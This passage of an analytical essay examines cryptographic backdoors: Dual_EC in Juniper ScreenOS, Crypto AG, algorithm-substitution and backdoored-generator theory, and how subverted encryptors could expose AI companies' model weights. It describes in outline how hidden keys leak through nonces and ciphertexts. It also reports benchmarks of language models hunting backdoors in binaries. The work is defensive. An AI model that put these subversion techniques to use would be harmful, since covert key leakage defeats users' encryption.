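Dropping Dual_EC from the list of approved generators, as NIST did, would not have been enough either, because Juniper never applied to have it certified. The company's certificates listed X9.31, which lost its approval at the start of 2016. By that February NIST had removed all the ScreenOS certificates from its active list, apparently because of this routine change rather than the backdoor. A laboratory working under FIPS 140-3 might catch a similar fault by reading the code closely, but it could have done the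 same under FIPS 140-2.

Certification is also slow. A certificate covers the version the laboratory examined, and ScreenOS's certificate dated from August 2009, three years before the intruder replaced Q in a maintenance release. Retesting every release would be difficult at the current pace. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel network module spent at least 341 days in NIST's queue, including 250 before the review began. A firewall vendor may need to fix several urgent flaws in that time.

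### Kleptography and algorithm substitution

These checks have a poor record. In the 1990s, Adam Young and Moti Yung began to study whether better ones could succeed or whether a skilled saboteur can always avoid detection. They called the field kleptography, and it covers the deliberate subversion of a cryptosystem so that its normal-looking output leaks secrets to the saboteur. A central idea is to put only the saboteur's public key in the device. Anyone who takes the device apart can then prove that it leaks, but cannot read what it leaks, because that requires the matching private key. In Dual_EC, Q serves as the public key and $d$ is the private key.

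Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, gave precise definitions for one part of the problem. In an algorithm-substitution attack, an agency replaces a program that encrypts messages under the user's key $K$ with another that also contains a key $\tilde K$ belonging to the agency. The messages must still decrypt normally. The paper then defines two opposite goals:

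- The agency wants its version to be undetectable. Even a tester who knows the users' keys should be unable to tell the real ciphertexts from the subverted ones without $\tilde K$.
- The users want security against surveillance. Even the agency, which has $\tilde K$ but not the users' keys, should be unable to tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart. If it cannot do that, it cannot learn anything from the subversion.

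The agency can defeat most common encryption schemes because they use randomness. Many of them begin each message with an initialization vector, a random value sent unencrypted. The subverted program replaces this value with the user's key encrypted under $\tilde K$, which also looks random. If the key and the vector are both 128 bits long, one message leaks the whole key.

A slower attack works against schemes without a convenient initialization vector. The program encrypts the message and applies to the ciphertext a secret function, based on $\tilde K$, that gives 0 or 1. It repeats this with new randomness until the result matches the next bit of the user's key. This takes two attempts per message on average, and 128 messages leak a 128-bit key. To anyone without $\tilde K$, the bits look random.

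As a defense, the paper proposes removing the randomness by using deterministic, stateful schemes. These replace the random value with something like a message counter and allow only one valid ciphertext for a given key, message and state, so a subverted program must produce either that ciphertext or one that will not decrypt. The paper proves that subverting such schemes gains the agency nothing, and that existing schemes such as GCM can be converted. Deterministic schemes are also easier to test, because a buyer can give the device and an independent program the same inputs and compare the outputs byte by byte.

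Later work has found limits to this defense. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, argue that it relies on an unrealistic assumption that the agency's subverted messages always decrypt. An agency might accept a rare failure that the user would blame on the network. Armour and Poettering, in *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, attack the receiving program, which the original analysis did not address. Colombo and Vizár (2025) prove that no encryption scheme is secure on its own if the agency can also steal keys from the device. Bellare, Jaeger and Kane (2015), in *Mass-surveillance without the State*, found attacks that break all randomized schemes and do not require the subverted program to keep track of what it has already leaked.

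Deterministic encryption would not have protected customers in either case. Crypto AG's machines were already deterministic once the operator had set the keys. They ran the cipher their maker intended, so an independent implementation of it would have produced the same weak keystream. In ScreenOS, the leak was in the key exchange, not in packet encryption. The 2014 paper explicitly excludes key exchange from its scope, but it mentions that a protocol's nonce could leak the state of a backdoored random number generator and so reveal future session keys. ScreenOS had essentially been doing this since 2008, though Juniper did not disclose the problem until 2015.

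### Backdoored generators

*A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, defines a backdoored generator as three algorithms. The first creates the public constants together with a trapdoor secret. The second is the generator, whose output must look random to anyone who has only the constants. The third uses the trapdoor secret to break the generator. It may merely distinguish the output from random data, recover the current state, or calculate any output, even an earlier one, from any other. Dual_EC's trapdoor does not allow this last attack.

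The main result of "A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators" is that anyone who can build a backdoored generator can build public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look random, and vice versa. To turn such an encryption scheme into a generator, the designer has each step create a fresh random key and encrypt it with his public key. The ciphertext becomes the output and the key becomes the next state. The output looks random to everyone else, but the designer can decrypt any block to recover the next state and compute the output that follows. Dual_EC works this way with the standard ElGamal scheme, except that it also drops some bits from each output.

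A generator can have a trapdoor like Dual_EC's without its bias, because there are encryption schemes whose ciphertexts look properly random. No statistical test could detect such a trapdoor. *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) showed that backdoors can be stronger still. In some generators that regularly mix in fresh randomness, someone who holds the trapdoor secret can work back from a single output through several of these refreshes to earlier output.

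The equivalence also means that a backdoor of this kind needs the mathematics of public-key encryption, which is slow and easy to notice. Dodis and colleagues suggest that this requirement explains why nobody has reported one built only from ordinary ciphers and hashes. Checkoway and colleagues found that Dual_EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31 to produce 32 bytes. A reviewer who finds elliptic-curve arithmetic inside a random number generator should ask what it is for, even if the output shows no flaws.

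### Hashing the output

An obvious precaution is to hash the generator's output before using it, as Checkoway and colleagues recommend for nonces. This would have stopped the attack on ScreenOS, which requires at least 26 bytes of a raw output block, because recovering those bytes from their hash is infeasible.

Dodis and colleagues prove, however, that a fixed hash is not a general solution, because a designer who knows which hash the customer will use can plan for it. Roughly, the generator tries several candidate outputs and releases one whose hash starts with the next bit of its secret state, much like the program that encrypts a message repeatedly. Dropping part of the hash does not help either.

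Adding a salt to the input of the hash does work. The salt is a random value that the customer adds and that the designer did not know when he built the generator. The proof holds even if the attacker learns the salt later. Ball, Dodis and Goldin (2023), in *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs*, note that no deterministic processing can make a single backdoored generator safe, then study combinations of several generators.

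The practical advice and the theorem are compatible. The designers of Dual_EC fixed its algorithm years before any particular customer chose a hash, so a plain hash is a good defense against it. A customer who does not trust the supplier of a new generator should also add a salt, which takes almost no extra work. In either case, the customer must make sure that the hash runs. Juniper had a second generator in place for much the same purpose, but it did not run.

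### Reading the source code

Some vendors let governments and large customers read their source code in a supervised room. An inspector who visited Juniper after 2008 would have found a routine that appeared to run Dual_EC and then X9.31, as the company said. Checkoway and colleagues report that several experienced researchers missed the bug in this routine, even though they already knew it probably contained one. Willem Pinckaers eventually found it. An inspector with a few days and millions of lines to read would have been unlikely to find it.

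The researchers recommend making cryptographic code locally auditable, so that a reader can understand a function without looking elsewhere. ScreenOS broke this rule in several places. Two routines used the same 32 bytes of memory for different purposes, and one changed the other's loop counter. A queue elsewhere in the software also usually made the device generate its nonce before its Diffie–Hellman number, the order an attacker needed to decrypt a connection from that connection's nonce alone. Someone who read only the main handshake code would have concluded that the order was the reverse.

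A customer can make it a purchasing rule to reject code that its reviewers cannot follow, without having to show that anything is wrong with the code. Such a rule would have put pressure on Juniper to simplify the 2008 release. It would have been less useful against the intruder's change, because the new random-looking constant was no harder to read than the one it replaced. To detect a change like that, a reviewer has to ask where the constant came from.

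An inspector also needs to know that the source he has read matches the product he will receive. Reproducible builds make this possible to check. The vendor sets up its tools so that the same source always produces identical firmware, and an independent party compiles the source and compares the result with the official release. Whether this would have exposed the intruder at Juniper depends on where he made the change. If he changed the main copy of the source, as the company's 2020 letter suggests, the independent build would have contained his Q and matched the official release. If he changed only the copy on the release server, which Bloomberg's sources say the hackers reached, a build from the engineers' source would have differed from the official release.

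Digital signatures have the same limitation. They show only that a release came from the vendor, and the altered releases did come from Juniper. Signatures are more useful against someone who intercepts a shipment and installs their own firmware, but only if the device checks them. Checkoway and colleagues installed modified firmware on a Juniper device that had no signing certificate, and they only had to correct a simple checksum.

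### Comparing releases

Researchers explained the VPN problem by comparing firmware releases. This worked quickly in December 2015 because Juniper had announced that something was wrong and had issued patched versions that differed little from the affected ones. In 2012, a customer comparing the new release with the previous one would have had to find the new Q among the ordinary changes.

He could have made this easier by keeping a list of values that should never change. Q is a good candidate because there is hardly ever an innocent reason to replace it in a maintenance release. Juniper was even better placed to do this. An automatic alert to someone outside the release team whenever a cryptographic constant changed would have taken little effort and might have ended the intrusion in 2012. It would not have detected any problem with Juniper's original Q.

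### Automated searches for backdoors

Software can now do part of this work. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that checks each change to an open-source program. Lily runs the new version on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to, for example, open a file or start another program. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce.

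The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source projects. It detected 90% of backdoors in single code changes and 83% in full releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. It also narrowed the suspicious code to fewer than a dozen lines, even in releases that changed millions. These good results depend on the assumption that any meaningful backdoor of this type must make system calls. The intruder's Q is a counterexample if we count it as a backdoor in the code, because ScreenOS made the same calls with either constant. Lily would have had a better chance of detecting the administrator password, if its generated inputs happened to include the password and the resulting session looked different from a normal login.

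Lily requires a trusted earlier version, and a vendor's customer often has only compiled firmware. Language models can search compiled firmware directly. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled the programs and removed the labels that help an analyst. They then gave the files to models equipped with reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks the model had to determine whether there was a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that contained it.

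In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The backdoors were deliberately easy for a skilled human analyst to spot. Claude Opus 4.5 found one in a web server in five minutes, after detecting that a library used a function for running shell commands. In another program, Opus 4.6 found the function that ran an attacker's commands but classified it as probably a legitimate feature, without checking where the commands came from.

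Across all models, 28% of the checks on clean programs produced a false alarm. The rate varied a lot by model and program. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49% detection with 17% false alarms, and a version of GPT-5.2 at 46% detection with no false alarms. For one clean program, Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative* reports correct results in 97% of runs.

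False alarms matter because real backdoors are rare. If one firmware release in 1,000 contains a backdoor, a model that detects 49% of backdoors and has a 17% false-alarm rate would flag about 170 clean releases and miss the bad one about half the time. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the set of clean programs was too small to show that its true rate is that low.

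The detection rates are probably out of date, because none of the listed models is newer than about March 2026 and models have improved quickly since. Organizing the search better can also help. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model divided the analysis of real firmware among many copies of itself. The copies inspected about 2.3 times as many files as earlier systems and raised about 5.6 times as many alerts. However, the copies were looking for ordinary vulnerabilities, and more alerts are useful only if most of them are correct.

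It is harder to predict how well a model would find the weaknesses in ScreenOS. The backdoors that Grabowski and colleagues describe run an attacker's commands, so the code contains a suspicious function call for the model to find. The new Q and the shared loop counter add no such call. But a buyer could ask the model narrower questions, such as whether X9.31 ever runs in the default configuration, or which function wrote the bytes that go into the nonce. The core of the relevant code is under 30 lines long when decompiled, and a reviewer can check the answers by running the device. I expect current models to do much better at such questions than at an open-ended search, though none of these benchmarks measures this.

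## Where AI infrastructure depends on vendor encryptors

An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. The weights travel over the company's networks along with training data, users' prompts and administrators' passwords, and different equipment encrypts each part of the route. A backdoor in one product would therefore expose only some of these secrets.

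The table assumes that an eavesdropper can record a link and break its encryption, and that the data has no second layer of encryption.

| Link | What encrypts it | What the eavesdropper gets |
|---|---|---|
| Between sites | MACsec in switches and routers, optical encryptors, IPsec gateways | Weights, training data |
| From offices and administrators to a site | VPN gateways and firewalls | Passwords, source code, internal documents |
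| Between servers | Network cards, or software on the servers | Weights, training data, prompts and answers |
| Between accelerators | The chips themselves, if the operator turns encryption on | Pieces of the weights, intermediate results |

### Lines between sites

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that training jobs with trillions of parameters need more power and space than one facility can offer. The company has built a dedicated optical network to join its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and near Atlanta. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, each accelerator (the kind of chip that does most of the calculation in AI) works on its own share of the job and then synchronizes gradients and weights with the others. Gradients are the corrections that training applies to the weights, so an eavesdropper who already had an older copy of the model could in principle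 use them to keep it up to date.

Microsoft does not mention encryption in its description of Fairwater. Its general policy, set out in *Define network encryption requirements*, is to use MACsec on its network hardware when Azure traffic travels between data centers through places it does not control. This policy presumably covers the Fairwater lines too. MACsec encrypts traffic between two neighboring devices. Normally one device creates the session key and sends it to the other, encrypted with a key they already share. If the first device takes the session key straight from a predictable generator, an eavesdropper doesn't need the shared key to learn the session key.

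Amazon's cloud division, AWS, encrypts at a lower level. According to its *MAC Security in Direct Connect*, it encrypts all data at the physical layer between its regions and the locations where customers plug in. A presentation by AWS (2023) shows an optical platform for links between data centers, with 400-gigabit ports and built-in AES-256 encryption. Amazon also uses its own custom network devices and software for AI clusters. When an operator designs its own equipment, there is no outside manufacturer for an agency to buy, the way the CIA and BND bought Crypto AG. But the operator still buys chips, and an intruder can change its source code, as one did at Juniper.

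Smaller AI companies rent computing capacity and must send their data to it. Microsoft does not encrypt traffic on ExpressRoute, its private-line service, when customers use private peering. Customers can run a VPN over the line, or add MACsec if they have ExpressRoute Direct. Those who choose a VPN often buy a gateway from a network vendor and then depend on that vendor's encryption, much as Juniper's customers did.

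Operators tend to publish the protocol and sometimes the key length, but not the make of the encryption chip, its firmware version or the source of its random numbers. An outsider can therefore learn that a line uses AES-256 but nothing about the parts that were compromised in ScreenOS.

### Remote administration

Engineers usually reach a data center through a VPN gateway or firewall. These are the products most like ScreenOS, and AI companies rarely say which ones they use.

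Breaking the VPN encryption may yield less than it would have in 2012, because administrators usually work over SSH or TLS inside the tunnel. An eavesdropper would see which machines they contact and when, but not what they type. Some older internal services, however, still send passwords or configuration files without encryption of their own. An administrator's password can be more useful than months of recorded traffic, because the attacker can log in and copy the model weights instead of waiting for someone to send them.

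### Traffic between servers

Inside a data center, servers load weights from storage, exchange gradients and pass on prompts. Google encrypts much of this traffic from one machine to another. According to Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, services authenticate each other and agree on keys with a Google protocol called ALTS. Where the servers have suitable network cards, the cards encrypt the traffic with another Google protocol, PSP, which gives each connection its own key. Google uses PSP within and between data centers.

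This moves trust from the line to the server. Someone who breaks the encryption on the optical line gets only data that the network card has already encrypted. But the card handles the plaintext, so its maker and firmware now matter as much as a VPN gateway's did. ALTS also combines an elliptic-curve key exchange with one designed to resist quantum computers, which should protect traffic recorded today from later decryption. A predictable random number generator would defeat both exchanges, as it did the key exchange in ScreenOS.

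Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, sells a similar capability. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports the company's claim that its DOCA software provides end-to-end encryption at up to 800 Gb/s. A customer who also relies on the encryption in Nvidia's accelerators gets several layers of encryption from one supplier. The layers protect against different eavesdroppers, but a problem at Nvidia could affect all of them.

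### Links between accelerators

The fastest connections are often the least protected. Google's policy does not cover ICI, which connects its own accelerators, or NVLink, which connects Nvidia's, and treats both as separate from the networks it describes.

Nvidia can encrypt NVLink as part of confidential computing, a mode in which the chip keeps a customer's data away from the owner of the server and proves to the customer which software it is running. Support depends on the generation:

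- On the H100 and H200, the mode for eight accelerators leaves NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA removed the encryption to improve performance.
- On the B200 and B300, NVIDIA supports NVLink encryption across up to eight accelerators. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, users waited for a driver release before it worked on the B200, although the chip already had the necessary hardware.
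- On the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for a whole rack, with 72 accelerators, 36 processors and the links between them.

Nvidia reports up to 98% of normal inference speed with confidential computing on, so the slowdown may no longer be a good reason to leave it off. This figure is the vendor's own benchmark and does not cover training. AI companies seldom disclose whether they use confidential computing for their most valuable models.

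These links are also hard to tap. An eavesdropper would need hardware inside the rack, and the NVLink traffic from one accelerator, at 1.8 terabytes per second, would fill a 20-terabyte disk in 11 seconds. The eavesdropper would do better to attack the place where the weights enter the rack. The greater danger from the accelerator's maker is probably a flaw in the firmware that enforces the isolation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, notes that the isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the B200) depends partly on the server's processor. It adds that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand.

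### How long it takes to send a model

Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It occupies $10^{12}$ bytes, or 1 terabyte. On a 400 Gb/s link it takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{4 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bits per second}} = 20\ \text{seconds}.$$

Sending the weights takes 40 seconds at two bytes per parameter. A gateway limited to 10 Gb/s needs a little over 13 minutes for the smaller version. An attacker therefore needs readable traffic for only a very short time compared with the more than three years that the altered ScreenOS releases were in circulation. An operator who discovers the weakness and patches it the next day protects later traffic but cannot take back the copy. Unlike a stolen password, which can be changed, stolen weights keep working and lose their value only as better models appear.

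The calculation somewhat overstates the eavesdropper's advantage, because it assumes that the eavesdropper knows which 20 seconds to keep. Recording everything on a 400 Gb/s link running at full capacity would take 4.3 petabytes of storage a day, or more than 200 disks of 20 terabytes. Operators also spread large transfers over many links, so someone who taps one of eight may get only an eighth of the model, which is probably of little use.

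These are real obstacles, but I don't think they would stop a state. If the weakness lets an attacker decrypt quickly, he can look at the traffic as it arrives and discard most of it. He can also wait, since a company that sends its model to several data centers, with a new version every few weeks, gives him many chances.

### Where the weights stay encrypted

Breaking a link's encryption exposes the model weights sent over it only if no higher network layer also encrypts them. Microsoft's *Double encryption* describes using TLS by default for traffic that leaves a data center and adding MACsec underneath. An eavesdropper who broke MACsec would still need a second weakness in the TLS software, which runs on different machines, to read the data.

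It is not clear how much training traffic gets this protection. Accelerators in different servers usually exchange data through network cards that bypass the operating system to save time, which also bypasses the software that normally runs TLS. Microsoft does not say whether it uses another upper layer of encryption on the Fairwater lines. Ordinary file transfers are easier to protect, because a company can encrypt a file of model weights before sending it and keep the key off the network equipment. An encryptor with a backdoor would then reveal only the file's size and destination.

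The layers of encryption end at the accelerator, which has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Thiergart and colleagues want data to be encrypted at its origin, readable only inside the accelerator, and encrypted again before it leaves. With this design, the company would have to trust the accelerator's maker, rather than network vendors, to keep the weights secret.

### Security levels for model weights

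The standard vocabulary for these risks comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. Security Level 5, or SL5, is meant to plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 ways to attack a model's weights, by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

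Thiergart and colleagues have since turned the fifth level into a draft standard, published in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A state with those resources could certainly try what the CIA and BND did with Crypto AG, which makes the draft's treatment of encryptors the most relevant guidance available. It has three main requirements:

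- Each connection between facilities must pass through at least two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other. The draft takes this from an NSA practice called the "Rule of Two".
- The encryptors must have FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or higher. Google's encryption in transit has Level 1.
- Systems with access to the most sensitive weights must sit in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. No network may connect one enclave directly to another, and large transfers between them must go on encrypted physical media.

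The two-supplier requirement directly targets the risk of an untrustworthy vendor. The certification level does less, because Level 3 mainly requires better protection against physical tampering and stricter control of who can operate the device. Neither would have revealed that ScreenOS never used its second random number generator.

The third requirement is the most drastic, and the drafters are unsure whether it is necessary. They list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series". If nobody can, companies may be unable to train one model across distant sites, at least with current methods. Microsoft is building its network for that purpose, so a large investment depends on the answer.

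The draft also leaves open whether commercial encryptors are good enough, or whether AI companies need the Type 1 equipment that the NSA certifies for American government use. Using Type 1 equipment would mean relying on the agency that designed Dual_EC. An American company worried mainly about China might accept this, since the NSA has its own reasons to keep that equipment secure. A European or Asian company would have more reason to hesitate, and might not be able to buy the equipment.

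No law requires any company to reach SL5. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the aim as giving American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years, and the draft now aims for 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, arguing in part that AI will make weaker attackers more capable. The draft lists senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors, with a disclaimer that being listed does not imply endorsement.

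In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the framework beyond weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model, with 44 ways to attack them and another five levels. These secrets are in source code, messages and people's heads. A brief conversation can reveal some of them, so slow links don't protect them. A ten-page memo of about 30 kilobytes crosses even a 1 Mb/s line in a quarter of a second, so the office VPN may matter more for protecting these secrets than the fiber between data centers.

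### Intrusions at F5, Juniper and Cisco

Three intrusions disclosed in 2025 show that capable attackers still target network vendors and their products. So far, neither the vendors nor outside investigators have reported that the attackers weakened encryption in any of the three intrusions.

The F5 breach is the closest to the Juniper case. F5, an American company, makes BIG-IP, which distributes traffic among servers and often decrypts TLS connections for them. In October 2025 F5 disclosed that a state-backed intruder had kept long-term access to its systems, including its BIG-IP development environment. The intruder took some of the source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 said it had no evidence that the intruder changed the code or its build and release systems, and two outside security firms supported this conclusion.

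That is much stronger assurance than Juniper's customers had. Juniper also reportedly noticed a source code theft in 2012, but it missed the new Q. The finding at F5 still depends on how well the reviewers could recognize a harmful change. Even if nobody altered the stolen code, it is dangerous because it helps an attacker find accidental flaws. The list of unfixed flaws saved the attacker some of that work.

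In March 2025, Google's security firm Mandiant reported that UNC3886, a group it links to China, had put backdoors on customers' Juniper MX routers that ran outdated versions of Juniper's Junos software. The group had valid login credentials and got around the system's protection against unauthorized programs by injecting its code into a trusted process. One of the backdoors could switch off logging. Juniper's official releases were clean, so comparing them would not have revealed the backdoors, and customers had to examine the running routers.

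In September 2025 Cisco disclosed attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls, which many organizations also use as VPN gateways. The attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in the firewalls' VPN web service. On some older models they also changed the software that starts the device, so their access survived reboots and upgrades. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the malware could capture packets, record administrators' commands and let the attackers' machines bypass the VPN's login check.

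Cisco's customers would have been exposed even if its encryption had been perfect, because a gateway handles unencrypted traffic before encrypting it and after decrypting it. A router that runs MACsec does too. At an AI company, a break-in to either device could reveal nearly as much as a ScreenOS-style backdoor, and would also give the attacker a way further into the network. The main disadvantage for the attacker is that a break-in leaves evidence on the device that investigators could find.

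Passive decryption, unlike an implant, leaves nothing for investigators to find, so the absence of a known recent case is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Accelerators have also faced a backdoor allegation. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

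Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer then published an essay, "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware," whose title became the company's slogan. A denial proves little by itself, as Juniper's false assurance of 2013 showed. But Nvidia would risk its business worldwide by installing a backdoor, and China's accusation remains unproven, since nobody has produced a chip that behaves as alleged.

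The obvious source of China's suspicion was the Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress had introduced two months earlier (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). To stop smuggling to China, the bill would require makers of AI chips to include technology to verify where exported chips are. In a common proposal, the chip answers a signed message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away.

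The location check reveals where the chip is but not which model it is running. It requires firmware that answers an outside server and a secret key in the chip, so the customer has to trust more code. A flaw in that code could give an attacker access, but the check itself would not weaken any encryption.

The bill has changed since then. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. Under that version, periodic inspections at the customer's site could count as a "chip security mechanism", so the Commerce Department could choose a method that adds nothing to the chip. The department would have a year to impose the requirement.

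A clause in the Chip Security Act prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. Supporters sometimes overstate the bill's safeguards. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, quotes this clause and maintains that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches.

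The industry's objections have weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that tracking is feasible. Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. On 30 November it announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* says can verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits.

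In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act would only show where chips are, and that Foster plans a bill next year requiring each advanced processor to verify a license before connecting. If a chip can't run without a license, whoever controls the licenses can shut it down. The mechanism would be public and therefore not a backdoor, but foreign customers would need Washington's permission to keep their chips running. This is close to what China accused Nvidia of building in secret.

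## Limiting what a subverted encryptor can reveal

A buyer who cannot rule out a backdoor can still arrange the network so that one subverted device reveals little. The right measure depends on the weakness. Crypto AG's customers had a bad cipher, even though their keys were good. Juniper's customers had predictable keys, which undermined otherwise good ciphers. The table shows what each measure would have done against an eavesdropper in each case.

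| Measure | Crypto AG's weak ciphers | ScreenOS's predictable VPN keys | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the data beforehand | Stops the attack | Stops the attack | Keys for every program that sends data |
| A second encryptor from an independent maker | Stops it if that device is sound | Stops it if that device is sound | Twice the equipment and upkeep |
| A strong secret in the handshake | No effect | Stops it | A separate key for each pair of sites |
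| Separate generators for nonces and keys | No effect | Stops it | The vendor has to change the firmware |
| Monitoring | No effect | No effect | Staff time |
| A physically separate network | Fewer people can record the traffic | Fewer people can record the traffic | Private lines |

### Encrypting before the traffic reaches the device

The most dependable measure is for the operator to encrypt the data before it reaches the encryptor, on its own computers, with software it has chosen and keys that never enter the vendor's equipment. An embassy with an H-460 could have enciphered each message with a one-time pad before typing it in. The NSA would then have broken the machine's cipher and found only random-looking letters, but the embassy would also have had little use for the machine.

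A company can protect a file of model weights in much the same way:

1. It generates a random 256-bit key on a computer it controls.
2. It encrypts the file with a standard cipher such as AES-256, in a mode that also detects tampering.
3. It encrypts the file's key with another key, which staff have already delivered to the receiving site.
4. It sends both over the link, through whatever encryptors happen to be there.

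The encryption takes little computation. If one processor core encrypts 2 gigabytes per second, a 1-terabyte model takes 500 seconds on one core and about 8 seconds on 64, which is less than the 20 seconds needed to send it at 400 Gb/s. Managing the keys is more work, because a company has many programs that move data, and a single forgotten backup job can send the same weights without this protection.

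This does not stop someone who breaks into the sending server and takes the file before encryption. The operator's software can also be faulty. Debian's OpenSSL bug was in the kind of software an operator would use for step 1, so it makes sense to keep the vendor's encryption switched on underneath.

### A second encryptor from another maker

An operator that cannot encrypt the data itself can send the traffic through two encryptors in a row. NSA's *Capability Packages* give instructions for protecting classified information with commercial products. The package for connecting sites, version 1.3.0 of 27 March 2026, requires two nested, independent tunnels across an untrusted network. Each tunnel can use IPsec or MACsec.

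Suppose one of the two is an altered ScreenOS gateway. If it is the outer device, the eavesdropper decrypts its tunnel and finds ciphertext from the other maker's device. If it is the inner device, he cannot decrypt its tunnel, because the outer tunnel hides the nonce he needs. Encrypting a Crypto AG machine's output with a sound cipher gives the same kind of protection.

Using two gateways requires a second set of equipment, keys and updates, and the link goes down when either device fails. The protection is also weaker against an implant than against passive decryption. A compromised inner gateway handles the plaintext and can leak bits of it by delaying packets or changing their size, and the outer gateway may pass these patterns on. This channel is probably too slow to leak a whole model, but it could carry a password or a key.

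The value of two layers depends on how likely they are to fail together. Assume, purely for illustration, that each encryptor has a 2% chance of subversion. If the two are independent, the chance that both are subverted is

$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004 = 0.04\%,$$

or 1 in 2,500. Now add a 0.5% chance of a shared cause that subverts both at once. The total becomes

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0004 \approx 0.0054 = 0.54\%,$$

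or about 1 in 185. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of that. A third layer exposed to the same cause would lower the total only to about 0.50%, whereas halving the shared risk would lower it to 0.29%. A buyer with two layers should therefore look for what they have in common before paying for a third.

Devices from different brands can contain the same code or chips. Several companies built products on RSA's BSAFE, so two brands could both have used Dual_EC with the same constants, and one secret number would have broken both. ScreenOS was closed software but contained code from OpenSSL, which many open-source products also use. Siemens's T-1000CA and NATO's Aroflex used the same two Philips chips.

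The 0.54% is the chance that both layers are subverted, not the chance that one eavesdropper can read the traffic. If the US had subverted one device and China the other, neither could read the data alone. This is a reason to buy the devices from makers in rival countries, though the law or customers will rule that out for many AI companies.

### Two brands and one eavesdropper

Of the reasons two vendors' machines might both be subverted, hidden control by the same agency is the one a buyer is least likely to find by examining the equipment. A government that distrusted Crypto AG in the 1990s could have turned to Omnisec, another Swiss firm, which had grown out of Gretag's encryption business. In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec had also sold manipulated machines and had ties to American intelligence. Much less is public about who controlled Omnisec than about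 who controlled Crypto AG. But if SRF's report is right, a single agency might still have been able to read a message encrypted with one firm's machine and then the other's.

A company register would not have helped much in identifying Crypto AG's owners. According to Crypto Museum, the firm belonged to a Liechtenstein holding with bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper. A law firm there created a blank transfer form that concealed the real owner, and it declined questions, citing client confidentiality. Even that law firm did not see the transfer when the BND handed its shares to the CIA in 1994. After press reports of outside involvement in the firm, its chief executive Armin Huber cited the holding as proof that such involvement was impossible, although the holding had made it possible.

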